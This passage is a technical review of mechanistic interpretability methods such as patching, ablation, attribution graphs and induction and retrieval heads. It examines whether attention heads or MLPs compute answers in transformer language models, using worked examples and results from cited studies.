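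*Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) uses knockout to find which layers read a particular token. Darade and Thorat trained small ten-layer transformers to find a chosen digit of a number written in another base, such as the sixteens digit of 255 in base 16. The models answered 99.8% of held-out questions correctly. They then stopped the answer positions from reading the token that specifies which digit to report. Blocking layer 0 alone had no effect, but blocking layers 0 and 1 cut accuracy to 73%, and blocking all ten cut it to 32%. Blocking only layers 4 to 9 barely changed accuracy, which shows that the answer positions read this token in the early layers.

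Since a knockout can also put the model in an unnatural state, Darade and Thorat followed it with a patch on the same route. For the answer positions only, they replaced the keys and values at the digit token with those from a second question, which asked for a different digit of the same number. They left the residual stream at the digit token unchanged. Patching layer 1 alone made the models give the second question's answer 68% of the time, with a range of 43% to 81% across three training runs.

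### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution needs only one run and no intervention. Let $d$ be the output vector for "garage" minus the output vector for "kitchen", and let $v_i$ be what component $i$ adds to the final stream. The component's score is

$$s_i = v_i \cdot d$$

Attribution is attractive because the scores of all components and the original embedding add up to the logit difference, apart from a constant, if we hold the scale of the final normalisation at its value from that run.

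But the score measures only what a component writes directly to the output. A head that fetches "garage" for a later MLP may write nothing along $d$ and score zero, even if the answer depends on it entirely. A component may also score highly even though a later one cancels its contribution. Li and colleagues therefore use attribution only to shortlist heads, which they then test by ablation and patching.

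### Three small circuits

Suppose two components have outputs $a$ and $b$, and that $a$, $b$ and the answer $y$ are all 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Ablating a component here means setting its output to 0.

In a chain, an attention head with output $a$ feeds an MLP with output $b$, and only the MLP writes the answer $y$, so $b = a$ and $y = b$. Patching the head's clean output into the corrupted run makes the MLP output 1, which gives 100% recovery. Patching the MLP's output directly also gives 100%, and ablating either component destroys the answer. The two recovery scores add up to 200%, so they can't be each component's share of the effect.

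Suppose two carriers back each other up, with $y = \min(1, a + b)$. Patching either one fully recovers the output, since $\min(1, 1 + 0) = 1$. Ablating either one leaves the output unchanged, since $\min(1, 0 + 1) = 1$. Each carrier is sufficient but not necessary, so an experimenter who ablates one component at a time will conclude that neither does anything.

Suppose an output requires both $a$ and $b$, so that $y = a \times b$. If both start at 0, patching either one to 1 gives $1 \times 0 = 0$ and recovers none of the output. If both start at 1, ablating either one to 0 removes all of it. Each is therefore necessary but not sufficient.

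| Circuit | Recovery from patching either one | Loss from ablating either one |
|---|---|---|
| chain: $b = a$, $y = b$ | 100% | 100% |
| backup: $y = \min(1, a + b)$ | 100% | 0% |
| joint: $y = a \times b$ | 0% | 100% |

Identifying a chain takes both ablation and patching, because a chain gives the same patching results as a pair of backups and the same ablation results as a joint requirement. In the joint case, patching $a$ changes nothing even though $a$ carries half of the information needed for the answer. This makes it risky to rely on the rule of thumb that *PatchLens* (2026) gives newcomers, which is that if a patch changes nothing, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere.

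Real circuits combine these patterns. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where an MLP neuron responds to both words and promotes "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are all necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head alone doesn't bring back the answer because "Peace" is still missing, but the neuron's clean output already includes the effects of the earlier components, so patching it is enough.

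Testing every component separately is slow in a large model, so researchers often use gradients to estimate the effects. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, one of two methods Li and Subramani use, multiplies the change in a component's output by the gradient of the score, averaged over points on a straight line between the corrupted and clean inputs. Suppose $a$ and $b$ both rise steadily from 0 to 1 along that line. For the joint circuit, the gradient with respect to $a$ is $b$, whose average is 1/2. For the backup circuit, the gradient is 1 until $a + b$ reaches 1 halfway along, then 0, so its average is also 1/2. The method gives each component half the credit in both circuits, so its scores don't show whether the components back each other up or are both required.

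When an attention head feeds an MLP in a chain, the two get identical scores from both patching and ablation, so even together these methods can't show which component did the computing. Path patching shows which comes first. But the MLP in this chain only repeats the number it receives, and it would get the same scores if it had computed something new.

### Attribution graphs

Whole heads and MLPs are coarse units. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, breaks the MLPs into smaller units called features and maps how these influence each other. The features belong to a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate the model's MLPs using a large set of features. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. Training penalises having many features active at once, so only about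 a hundred are active at a typical token. Many of these respond to something a person can name.

The imitation is imperfect. With the transcoder in place of the MLPs, an 18-layer model chose the same next word as the original on about 50% of test prompts (excluding easy ones). To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add correction terms that make up the difference exactly. They also freeze every attention weight and normalisation scale at the value it had in the original run. Between one feature and the next, all remaining effects are linear, so each has a definite size:

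$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of the source feature, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total strength of the linear paths from the source feature to the target feature, including paths through attention heads. These effects are the edges of the attribution graph, and each feature's input is the sum of the edges leading into it. Pruning removes about 90% of the nodes while keeping about 80% of the explained behaviour.

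The model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The attribution graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for saying words with D, A and G, respectively, in the right place, and then to a feature for saying "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues check such graphs by boosting or suppressing features in the original model. The graphs' predictions were reasonably accurate for effects a few layers later but much less accurate for effects many layers later.

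Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph can't show why a head attends to one token rather than another. For "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph links the earlier "Sally" to the answer "Sally", but it doesn't show why the head attended to that word, which is the hard part of the task. Ameisen and colleagues report that this makes their graphs essentially useless for many prompts.

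Freezing the attention weights also limits what a graph can show about the roles of attention and MLPs. The only non-linear steps left are in the features that replace the MLPs, so the graph will show attention carrying information and MLPs transforming it, whatever the model really does. The graph also has no edge for an MLP that changes where a later head reads, as in the earlier example with "parcel". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a 2026 study that uses the same kind of graph, acknowledges this omission.

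Attribution graphs can use the model's own MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) built graphs this way and found that only one of the two transcoder families it tested did better than the neurons on a standard measure at practical sizes.

### Explaining where a head looks

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added much of the missing part. An attention score, before the softmax, is a product of the streams at two positions. If each stream is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features. With query-side features $q_m$ of activity $\alpha_m$ and key-side features $k_n$ of activity $\beta_n$,

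$$s = \sum_m \sum_n \alpha_m \beta_n\, (q_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, k_n)$$

plus terms for biases and for whatever the features fail to capture. (The division by $\sqrt{d_h}$ is left out.) Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph. To keep that calculation manageable, they use features of the residual stream at every layer instead of transcoder features. The price is that effects passing through an MLP are no longer linear.

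On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the attention of some heads depended on a match between features for names of aunts and uncles. Removing the feature for these names from the key side at "Sally" made Claude 3.5 Haiku stop repeating "Sally" and predict common names for aunts instead.

Kamath and colleagues also asked the model whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the colour suited the fruit, and others did so when it didn't, as with "red". The heads then wrote features marking the statement as plausible or implausible. Steering the query from yellow toward red moved the attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Whether the two match depends on both the colour and the fruit, so unless an earlier layer had already made the match readable, these heads transformed the evidence through where they attended. A graph with frozen attention would have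 missed this. Kamath and colleagues call the conclusion preliminary, and they don't know exactly what information the heads' output-value matrices use.

Their method explains a head's score for one position but not how that score competes with the scores for other positions, and they had to search by hand for features that kept a head from attending elsewhere. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the query-key space into a few interpretable components. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer positions. After this training, about 16 times fewer pairs of positions were needed to explain 90% of the attribution, but the resulting graphs describe the retrained model rather than the original.

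*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a head that helps Claude 3.5 Haiku pick the right option in multiple-choice questions. The ordinary texts on which the head was most active included no multiple-choice questions. It seems to have a broader role in finding earlier material that the model is about to repeat, so "answer selection" described the experimenters' prompts better than the head's function.

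### The usual inference

Studies that assign a role to a sublayer often rely on an argument like this, where S is the sublayer:

1. Intervening on S changes the answer.
2. No other route masks or inflates the effect.
3. S computes the signal and does not merely pass it on.
4. The result does not depend on the replacement value, unit or prompts chosen.

Therefore S converts the evidence into the answer.

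An ablation or a patch establishes the first premise directly. The other three need evidence of their own, and each can fail.

Premise 2 fails in the backup circuit, where ablating one carrier has no effect because the other still delivers the signal. Trained models can also compensate actively. Kamath and colleagues got the same effect by steering fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention of all the others. The measured effect can also be too large, for example when a knockout makes a head read more of the wrong word.

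Premise 3 fails in the chain, where an MLP that only repeats its input gets a perfect score in both directions. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Activation patching finds where information takes effect during a run, so the paper looks for the source of a behaviour in the weights, by comparing a specialised model with its base model. To support premise 3, an experimenter has to compare what is readable before and after S and show that S transforms in the sense defined earlier. Intervening on the output of S can't show this, however large the effect.

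Premise 4 fails for the head whose ablation effect is 2.5, 0.5 or 1, depending on the replacement. Results also depend on whether whole components or individual neurons are ablated. Li and Subramani found that ablating the heads and MLPs selected for one task damaged other tasks about as much, whereas sets of individual neurons were far more specific to their task.

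## Answers stated in the text: finding and copying

When the prompt contains the answer, attention alone can in principle find it and copy it to the last position. Early studies looked almost entirely at attention heads, and many later ones do too.

### How an induction head completes a repeated sequence

Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in two-layer models. Given a sequence "A B ... A", an induction head raises the score of B. In "The parcel is in the garage. The parcel is in the", A is "the" and B is "garage". Two heads in successive layers do the work:

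1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at "garage" attends one position back and copies "the" into the stream at "garage". That stream now holds both the word "garage" and the fact that "the" came before it.
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the final "the" forms a query from its own token. The query matches the key of any position whose previous token was "the". Only "garage" qualifies, because the capitalised "The" before "parcel" is a different token.
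3. The induction head copies "garage" into the final stream, in a form that raises the score of "garage".

A single layer can't do this. In the first layer, the key at "garage" reflects only that word and its position, so a query for "the word after 'the'" has nothing to match.

The induction head's attention weight on the match falls as the number of other positions grows. If the match scores 8 and every other position scores 0, the weight is 0.97 with 99 other positions but only 0.23 with 9,999. A head that copies reliably within a paragraph can therefore fail in a long document unless its match score is high enough.

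All three steps are routing, as defined earlier. Each word was readable at the position where a head read it, and the heads only selected the positions to read from and moved the words. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works*, a 2024 survey, points out that this account involves only attention heads and leaves out the MLPs.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how training produces induction heads, using a minimal task and a modified transformer. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights, and found that only three of these dimensions account for the emergence of an induction head. The time until one emerges grows with the square of the context length.

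*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) made the much broader claim that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, even in large models. Ablations support part of this claim. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zero-ablating every induction head reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting synthetic token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance, so other components could partly perform the task. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference. However, Yin and Steinhardt argued in 2025 that function-vector heads, which carry information about which task to perform, matter more for tasks taught by a few examples.

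### How GPT-2 small picks a name

The next word after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be "Mary". Both names appear in the prompt, so the model has to pick the right one to copy.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how GPT-2 small, the smallest model in the GPT-2 family, does this with 26 attention heads in seven classes. In outline, the circuit works as follows:

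1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and record this in the stream.
2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) read that record and write a signal that changes the queries of later heads.
3. Because of the changed queries, name-mover heads at "to" attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", and copy the name they attend to.

The circuit also has backup name movers, which can take over when an experimenter ablates the main ones. Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit was faithful, complete and minimal. The results supported their explanation but also revealed gaps. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model got only 79.7% of prompts right, so a full account would also have to explain its errors on the rest.

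In principle, the name task requires no transformation. Suppose one head at "to" attends equally to the two names in the first clause and writes half of each. A second head attends to the later "John" and writes minus half of it. The sum is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{John} + \text{Mary}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{John} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Mary}$$

GPT-2 small uses a different method, but this one shows that two heads are enough, provided they can find the names.

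MLPs may help the model find the names. If a name mover's query matches a feature that marks names, something must have written that feature for "John" and "Mary", and it could have been an early MLP. We know from the 26 heads which components use such features, but not which ones wrote them.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

The induction heads described so far copy one token at a time. That doesn't work for translations such as "pommes de terre" to "potatoes", where the tokens don't match one to one. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of induction head that copies whole words or concepts. They studied Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

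To find these heads, they built prompts in which a sequence containing a multi-token word, such as "waxwing", occurs twice. They patched each head's output at the token just before the word's second occurrence and measured the effect on the probability of the word's second token. A head that copies only the next token should have no effect on the token after that. When random tokens replaced the words, the largest effects were at most a third as large, which suggests that the heads copy meaningful units rather than arbitrary lists of tokens.

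The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When the model is about to copy "windowpane", which is split into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attend to "window" and concept heads attend to "ane", the word's last token.

Feucht and colleagues then mean-ablated each kind of head while the models completed lists of ten words. In Llama-2-7B, ablating concept heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but left the copying of nonsense tokens intact. Ablating token heads did the reverse. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, as in the backup circuit from the previous section, where one carrier is enough. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating token heads gave less clear results.

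With its top 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2-7B paraphrased sentences it should have copied, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

To test what the concept heads carry, Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7B from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, and patched them into a prompt that translated another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". When they patched function-vector heads instead, the output language changed but the word did not.

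A concept head can copy a word's meaning from the word's last token only if an earlier component has put the meaning there. Feucht and colleagues cite evidence that both neurons and attention heads combine tokens into words, but they intervened only on heads, so their results don't show how much of what the heads copy comes from MLPs.

### Finding the answer in a long passage

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) moved from short prompts to long documents. It used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a short sentence (the needle) among irrelevant passages and asks the model to retrieve it. A head counts as retrieving a token if the model outputs that token while the head gives its highest attention weight to the same token in the needle. As *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) explains, a head's retrieval score measures the overlap between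 the tokens it retrieves and those in the needle:

$$\text{retrieval score} = \text{average over tests of } \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here $g_h$ is the set of tokens the head retrieves and $k$ is the needle. A head that retrieves seven of a needle's ten distinct tokens scores 0.7 on that test. Models made from the same base model by chat training or further training on long texts used the same retrieval heads.

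The score measures where a head attends, which need not determine the answer. In *SELFELICIT*, Liu, Amjad and colleagues (2025) found that deeper layers attended much more to the relevant sentences than to the rest of a passage, even when the model answered wrongly. They used this attention to mark relevant sentences in the prompt and ran the model again. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require several facts, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's exact-match score from 58.9% to 68.5%, so the model had not been making full use of the sentences it attended to.

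### Circuits for extractive question answering

In extractive question answering, the answer is a stretch of text in the passage. Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, tested MLPs as well as attention heads on this task. In Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3, they compared the circuit the model uses when it answers from the passage with the one it uses when it answers from memory.

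The researchers prepared 1,000 questions with altered passages for each circuit. For the context circuit, they replaced the true answer with a similar one, so a passage might place the Space Needle in New York rather than Seattle. For the memory circuit, they replaced the answer with a dash, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training.

They then patched each component's output from a corrupted run into the clean run at the last position, while restoring all the other components to their clean values. This measures only the component's direct effect on the output. The score was

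$$1 - p(\text{answer after the patch})$$

so a high score means that the patch removed the answer. The score does not subtract the answer's original probability. If that was 0.6, a patch that changed nothing would still score 0.4.

| | Context circuit | Memory circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | about 10 are enough for a score above 0.95 | more than 30 for a relatively high score |
| Attention layers | 4 or 5 are enough for a score above 0.95 | more than 15 for a relatively high score |
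| MLPs | low scores in Vicuna and Phi-3, but 0.9 for one MLP in Llama-3-8B | higher scores than the top context MLPs in all three models |

The pattern fits the common account fairly well, except in Llama-3-8B, where the last layer's MLP had a large direct effect even when the answer came from the passage. Basu and colleagues suggest that differences in pre-training may explain this. The score uses the probability of a single answer without comparing it with that of a rival answer, so it doesn't show whether this MLP selects the answer or only amplifies the attention heads' output.

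In the memory cases, Basu and colleagues could also push the models back to the passage. Increasing attention to the answer position in three layers made them use the passage's answer on 92% of questions. Ablating the top memory MLPs did so on 68%. (The main text describes this as mean ablation, but the appendix describes setting the outputs to zero.)

The low MLP scores in Vicuna and Phi-3 reflect only direct effects at the last position. The test does not measure any contribution an MLP makes by processing tokens in the passage or by changing the input to later attention heads.

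### Heads that read the prompt and heads that recall facts

Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, sorted attention heads by whether they draw on the prompt or on knowledge from training, using instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They traced an output score backwards through the network to assign each head a share of it. They then ranked the heads by their average share when the model answered from an altered passage minus their average share when it answered correctly with no passage. They called the top 100 "in-context heads" and the bottom 100 "parametric heads".

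Ablating 20 of the relevant heads lowered recall, the measure of correct answers, by 14% to 64% across the settings tested in Llama. Ablating all 100 lowered it by 44% to 69%, while ablating random heads had little effect. The heads were selected on the NQ-Swap dataset, but ablating them also reduced performance on a second dataset, TriviaQA. Removing 20 in-context heads reduced performance about as much as removing 100 heads chosen only by how much they attend to the answer, which is further evidence that attention weights imperfectly predict a head's effect.

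Ablating in-context heads also hurt performance when there was no passage. Kahardipraja and colleagues explain this by dividing them into task heads, which read the question, and retrieval heads, which copy the answer. They tested each group, and the parametric heads, on prompts made from short biographies:

| Heads in Llama-3.1-8B | Intervention | Recall | Recall with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
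| task | insert their outputs from a question into a prompt without one | 94.75% | 18.00% |
| retrieval | raise their attention to a poem title hidden in the text | 93.45% | 15.94% |
| parametric | insert their outputs about one person into a question about another | 38.84% | 6.68% |

The retrieval experiment shows that these heads copy what they attend to. Kahardipraja and colleagues set the attention by hand, so the experiment doesn't test how the heads find what to copy. The parametric experiment shows that the heads carry facts about a person, but an earlier MLP could have supplied those facts. The researchers intervened only on heads, and they list the interaction with MLPs as an open question.

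### The order of the passage and the answer options

By the time a retrieval head copies from a token's residual stream, earlier layers may have changed that stream a great deal. Results on multiple-choice questions show this. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested 21 models on four reading-comprehension benchmarks. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came first, followed by the question and the options, and 54.5% when the passage came last.

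Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so when the options come before the passage, their residual streams contain no information about it. The last position can still attend to both, but it has to compare the passage with options that earlier layers processed without it. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points.

Ok and Lee tested this explanation by blocking attention from the options to the passage in prompts that put the passage first. This lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on the four benchmarks from 71.9% to 55.6%. Its accuracy with the passage last was almost the same, 55.2%, as their explanation predicts.

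The average loss across all 21 models was 26.8 points, but that figure probably overstates how much the lost information matters. On the science benchmark SciQ, Qwen2.5-3B scored 97.8% with the passage first and about 93% with it last. Blocking attention from the options to the passage cut its accuracy to 24.5%, roughly chance for four options. The options also lack access to the passage when it comes last, so the intervention must have disrupted something else.

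In the middle and later layers, Ok and Lee patched the streams at the option tokens, copying them from prompts with the passage first into prompts with the passage last. Average accuracy rose by 6.0 points, and Qwen3-4B gained 16.6, but Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.45. For Llama, the route from passage to options therefore looks necessary for full accuracy, but restoring the option streams alone did not improve it.

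Flan-T5 models, whose encoders process text in both directions, had a gap of 2.3 points between the two orders. BERT and similar models had almost no gap, but their accuracy was close to chance on both orders. FalconMamba-7B, which processes text from left to right without attention, had a gap of 18.5 points. The difficulty therefore comes from processing text in one direction rather than from attention itself.

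### What the MLPs may do before the answer is copied

The experiments above give strong evidence that attention heads move answers stated in the text to the output. Testing the stronger claim that MLPs play no part in answering such questions would require an experiment that could detect MLP contributions before this last step.

| Study | What the experimenters changed | Test of MLPs |
|---|---|---|
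| Feucht and colleagues | outputs of attention heads | none |
| Kahardipraja and colleagues | outputs and attention weights of heads | none |
| Basu and colleagues | direct effects of heads and MLPs | mainly direct effects at the last position |
| Ok and Lee | attention from options to passage, and whole streams at the options | no separate test |

Suppose a passage places the Space Needle in Seattle and the question asks where it is. The query of a head at the last position might match keys for places associated with the Space Needle. For "Seattle" to match, its key has to encode more than the token's identity. An MLP at "Seattle" could add the feature "city", using an association stored in its weights. Like the MLP in the earlier "parcel" example, it would change where the head attends without writing anything at the last position. Basu and colleagues' main test would miss this effect,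 as would any experiment that ablates only heads.

Kamath and colleagues' "Aunt Sally" experiment is some evidence that heads match on such features. But the researchers intervened on the residual stream, where either an MLP or an earlier head could have written the feature.

A direct test would replace the MLP outputs at the passage tokens with their averages over unrelated prompts, leaving the MLPs at the last position unchanged. The experimenter would run it twice, once letthe attention weights change and once with them fixed at their values from the unmodified run. If the model failed to give the answer only when the attention weights could change, the MLPs had helped the heads find the answer. If it failed both times, the MLPs had also helped produce the information the heads copied.

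## Answers weighed from several pieces of evidence

No single word in the prompt answers "Do more reports support open than closed?", so the model has to combine the reports. As the earlier nine-to-seven example showed, an attention head can do this by averaging, provided it can already read which answer each report supports. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained models work this way.

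### Counting letters in Pythia-410M

Li and colleagues started with prompts that have almost no meaning. They gave Pythia-410M a sequence of 200 letters, some B and some C, followed by 50 As and a fixed cue to answer either "various" or "successful", neither of which is correct. They measured how far the logit difference between the two words moved when the sequence changed from 50 Bs and 150 Cs to 150 Bs and 50 Cs, and called this shift the count effect. Ordinary language would make the test harder to interpret, because changing the balance of evidence also changes the wording, which can trigger other learned associations.

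They arranged the letters in four orders. With all the Bs first, the count effect was only 0.24, which changes the odds by a factor of about 1.3. In random order, it was 3.18, a factor of about 24.

To find the heads responsible, they ranked all 384 heads by direct logit attribution, kept 192, tested those one at a time and kept the best 48. They then built a set of up to twelve from these, each time adding the head that most improved the average of the removal and recovery scores defined earlier. They intervened only at the final position.

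| Order of the letters | Count effect | Heads selected | Removal | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all Bs first | 0.24 | 1 | 90.6% | 97.4% |
| all Cs first | 1.97 | 12 | 65.5% | 75.9% |
| alternating | 1.66 | 3 | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| random | 3.18 | about 7 | 86.6% | 82.3% |

Random sets with the same number of heads in the same layers removed only 2% to 7% of the effect. When all the Cs came at the start, the first head selected removed just 14%, and the score was still rising when the search reached its limit of twelve heads. So the same change in counts can act through one head or through many, depending on the order of the letters.

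The selected heads also mattered for counts that were not used to select them. On three new pairs of counts, such as 75 against 125, ablating the heads removed 61% to 84% of the effect on average. However, heads selected for one pair of answer words rarely worked as well for another.

"Count effect" is a slightly inaccurate name, because adding Bs also changes the positions of the letters. When Li and colleagues kept the counts fixed and changed only the order, the logit difference moved by 0.32 to 1.85, so the model was not simply counting.

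### Where the heads look and what they write

A head's output can change with the numbers of Bs and Cs in two ways. Its attention can shift toward one of the letters, or its attention can stay even while the average it writes changes. For example, a head might give each of the 200 letters a weight of 1/200 and read +1 at every B and −1 at every C. It would then write −0.5 when there are 50 Bs and +0.5 when there are 150.

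Li and colleagues separated the two by patching either the attention pattern alone or the written content alone, for a few representative heads in each order:

| Order of the letters | Recovery from where the heads looked | Recovery from what they wrote |
|---|---|---|
| all Bs first | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| all Cs first | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| alternating | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| random | 0.18 | 0.85 |

In three of the orders, the effect came mainly through what the heads wrote. When all the Cs came first, the heads' attention mattered too, and their attention to the Cs changed with the counts. The two scores in each row don't have to add up to 1, because a head multiplies its attention weights by what it reads.

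Averaging letters in this way is routing under the definition used here. The embedding table already makes B and C distinguishable at their own positions, so an attention head only has to average them. A model could therefore do the letter task without any MLPs.

It is unclear whether Pythia-410M does without MLPs, because Li and colleagues tested heads at the final position and not the paths from heads to MLPs. The MLPs in thirteen later layers can read the output of a head in layer 10, so ablating that head also removes their response to it. The heads' direct contributions to the output did predict the effects of ablation quite well, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.92 across 500 sampled sets of heads per order. But the correlations would be just as high if later MLPs doubled every head's contribution, because correlation ignores constant factors.

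### Sixteen reports about open and closed

The second half of the study used the sixteen-report task introduced earlier, in which counting the words doesn't help. Here is one way to balance them:

| Report | Prompt in which open leads 12 to 4 | Prompt in which closed leads 12 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The item is open. | 6 | 2 |
| The item is not closed. | 6 | 2 |
| The item is closed. | 2 | 6 |
| The item is not open. | 2 | 6 |

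Both prompts contain "open", "closed" and "not" eight times each. A head that averaged the raw words evenly would produce the same output for both, so the model has to combine each "not" with the word after it, either before the heads pool the reports or while they do so.

Pythia-410M chose correctly between "yes" and "no" 77.2% of the time on new pairs of states and new phrasings, where guessing would give 50%. It answered a question and its reversed version both correctly 60.4% of the time. Li and colleagues then ablated three sets of eight heads:

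| Eight heads selected on | Fall in accuracy | Removal of the evidence effect |
|---|---|---|
| the reports themselves | 15.2 points | 73.4% |
| letter sequences, with "yes" and "no" as the answers | 8.2 points | 42.8% |
| nothing (random heads from the same layers) | 0.8 points | 5.9% |

The middle row is the surprising one, because those heads were selected without using any sentences. A larger follow-up found similar drops of 7.4 points in Pythia-410M, 8.6 in Pythia-1B and 4.9 in GPT-2, but gave no confidence intervals for the models.

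One explanation is that the same heads pool evidence whether it consists of letters or of reports. Another is that they help write "yes" and "no" in any task with those answers. Li and colleagues say their results can't distinguish the two. They also don't locate the step that combines "not" with "open". Either an MLP at the last word of each report or a pair of attention heads, as in the construction given earlier, could perform it. The experiment therefore supports the common account's claim about attention but doesn't test its claim about MLPs, even though the task requires some component to perform a transformation.

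### Bayesian updating

A majority vote treats every report alike. Bayes' rule weighs each one by how much more likely it would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false:

$$\frac{P(\text{open} \mid \text{report})}{P(\text{closed} \mid \text{report})} = \frac{P(\text{open})}{P(\text{closed})} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{open})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{closed})}$$

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds after taking the report into account. With several reports, the posterior odds from one become the starting point for the next, provided the reports are independent once we know the true state. A second report copied from the first is not independent of it, so it should leave the odds unchanged.

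In the most ambitious version of the common account, attention gathers the evidence and the MLP performs this update. Coppola (2026), in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, argues for it with proofs that a computer has checked. A Bayesian network is a diagram of propositions and the probabilistic links between them, and belief propagation is a method for updating each proposition from its neighbours. In Coppola's construction, each token position holds the current probability of one proposition. Attention heads copy the probabilities of two neighbours, $m_0$ and $m_1$, into separate slots in the stream. The MLP then combines them:

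$$\frac{m_0 m_1}{m_0 m_1 + (1 - m_0)(1 - m_1)}$$

Suppose "open" and the alternative start out equally likely, and that one report alone would raise the probability of "open" to 0.8 and another alone would raise it to 0.7. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for "open" and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 for the alternative, so the combined probability of "open" is 0.56/(0.56 + 0.06), or about 0.90. Each layer performs one round of updating, so evidence from more distant propositions takes more layers to arrive. If the network of propositions has no loops, enough rounds give the exact answer.

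A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training produces them. Coppola also proves that, for any choice of weights, a transformer whose MLPs use the sigmoid function performs a weighted form of belief propagation on some network implied by those weights. Because this holds even for random weights, it can't show what a trained model has learned. Dherin and colleagues' identity has the same limitation. Coppola further proves that a sigmoid transformer with exact posteriors for all inputs must have the constructed weights. This would identify the weights of a model that met the condition, but the language models in this literature use other activation functions, and nobody expects their probabilities to be exact.

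The need for an MLP also depends on how the model encodes its beliefs. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds into addition, and the same update becomes

$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.2} + \log\frac{0.7}{0.3} = 1.39 + 0.85 = 2.23$$

A log-odds of 2.23 is again a probability of about 0.90. If the residual stream at each report already holds that report's log-odds, two heads can write 1.39 and 0.85 in the same direction, and the stream adds them. The final softmax turns the sum into a probability. Attention then does the whole update by routing. An MLP is necessary if the stream stores probabilities, as in Coppola's construction, but may be unnecessary if it stores log-odds. We can find out which of the two a trained model stores only by examining it.

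### Transformers trained on problems with known answers

Aggarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained small transformers on problems whose exact posterior can be calculated. Every batch contained new problems, and there were far too many possible problems to memorise.

In the first task, a secret rule pairs each of 20 inputs with a different one of 20 outputs (a bijection). The prompt contains some of the pairs, followed by a new input whose output the model must predict. After five pairs, fifteen outputs remain, all equally likely, so the entropy is $\log_2 15$, or 3.91 bits. A sixth pair leaves fourteen outputs and 3.81 bits, a drop of only 0.10. The drop is a full bit only when the number of candidates goes from two to one, so Aggarwal and colleagues' remark that the entropy falls by one bit with every revealed pair doesn't follow from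 their formula.

The second task uses a hidden Markov model, a system that moves at random among hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The prompt specifies the probabilities for a system with five states and then lists the symbols. At every step the transformer has to give the probability of each hidden state. The exact calculation uses the previous step's probabilities to work out how likely each state is after the next move, multiplies each result by the probability that the state emits the observed symbol, and rescales the products to add up to 1.

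The score is the average gap, in bits, between the entropy of the model's prediction and the correct entropy. The transformers trained on sequences of 20 steps:

| Network | Bijection | Hidden states, 20 steps | Hidden states, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| transformer | 0.003 | 0.000075 | 0.029 |
| transformer without attention in its top two layers | not reported | 0.0016 | 1.79 |
| MLP-only network of similar size | 1.85 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

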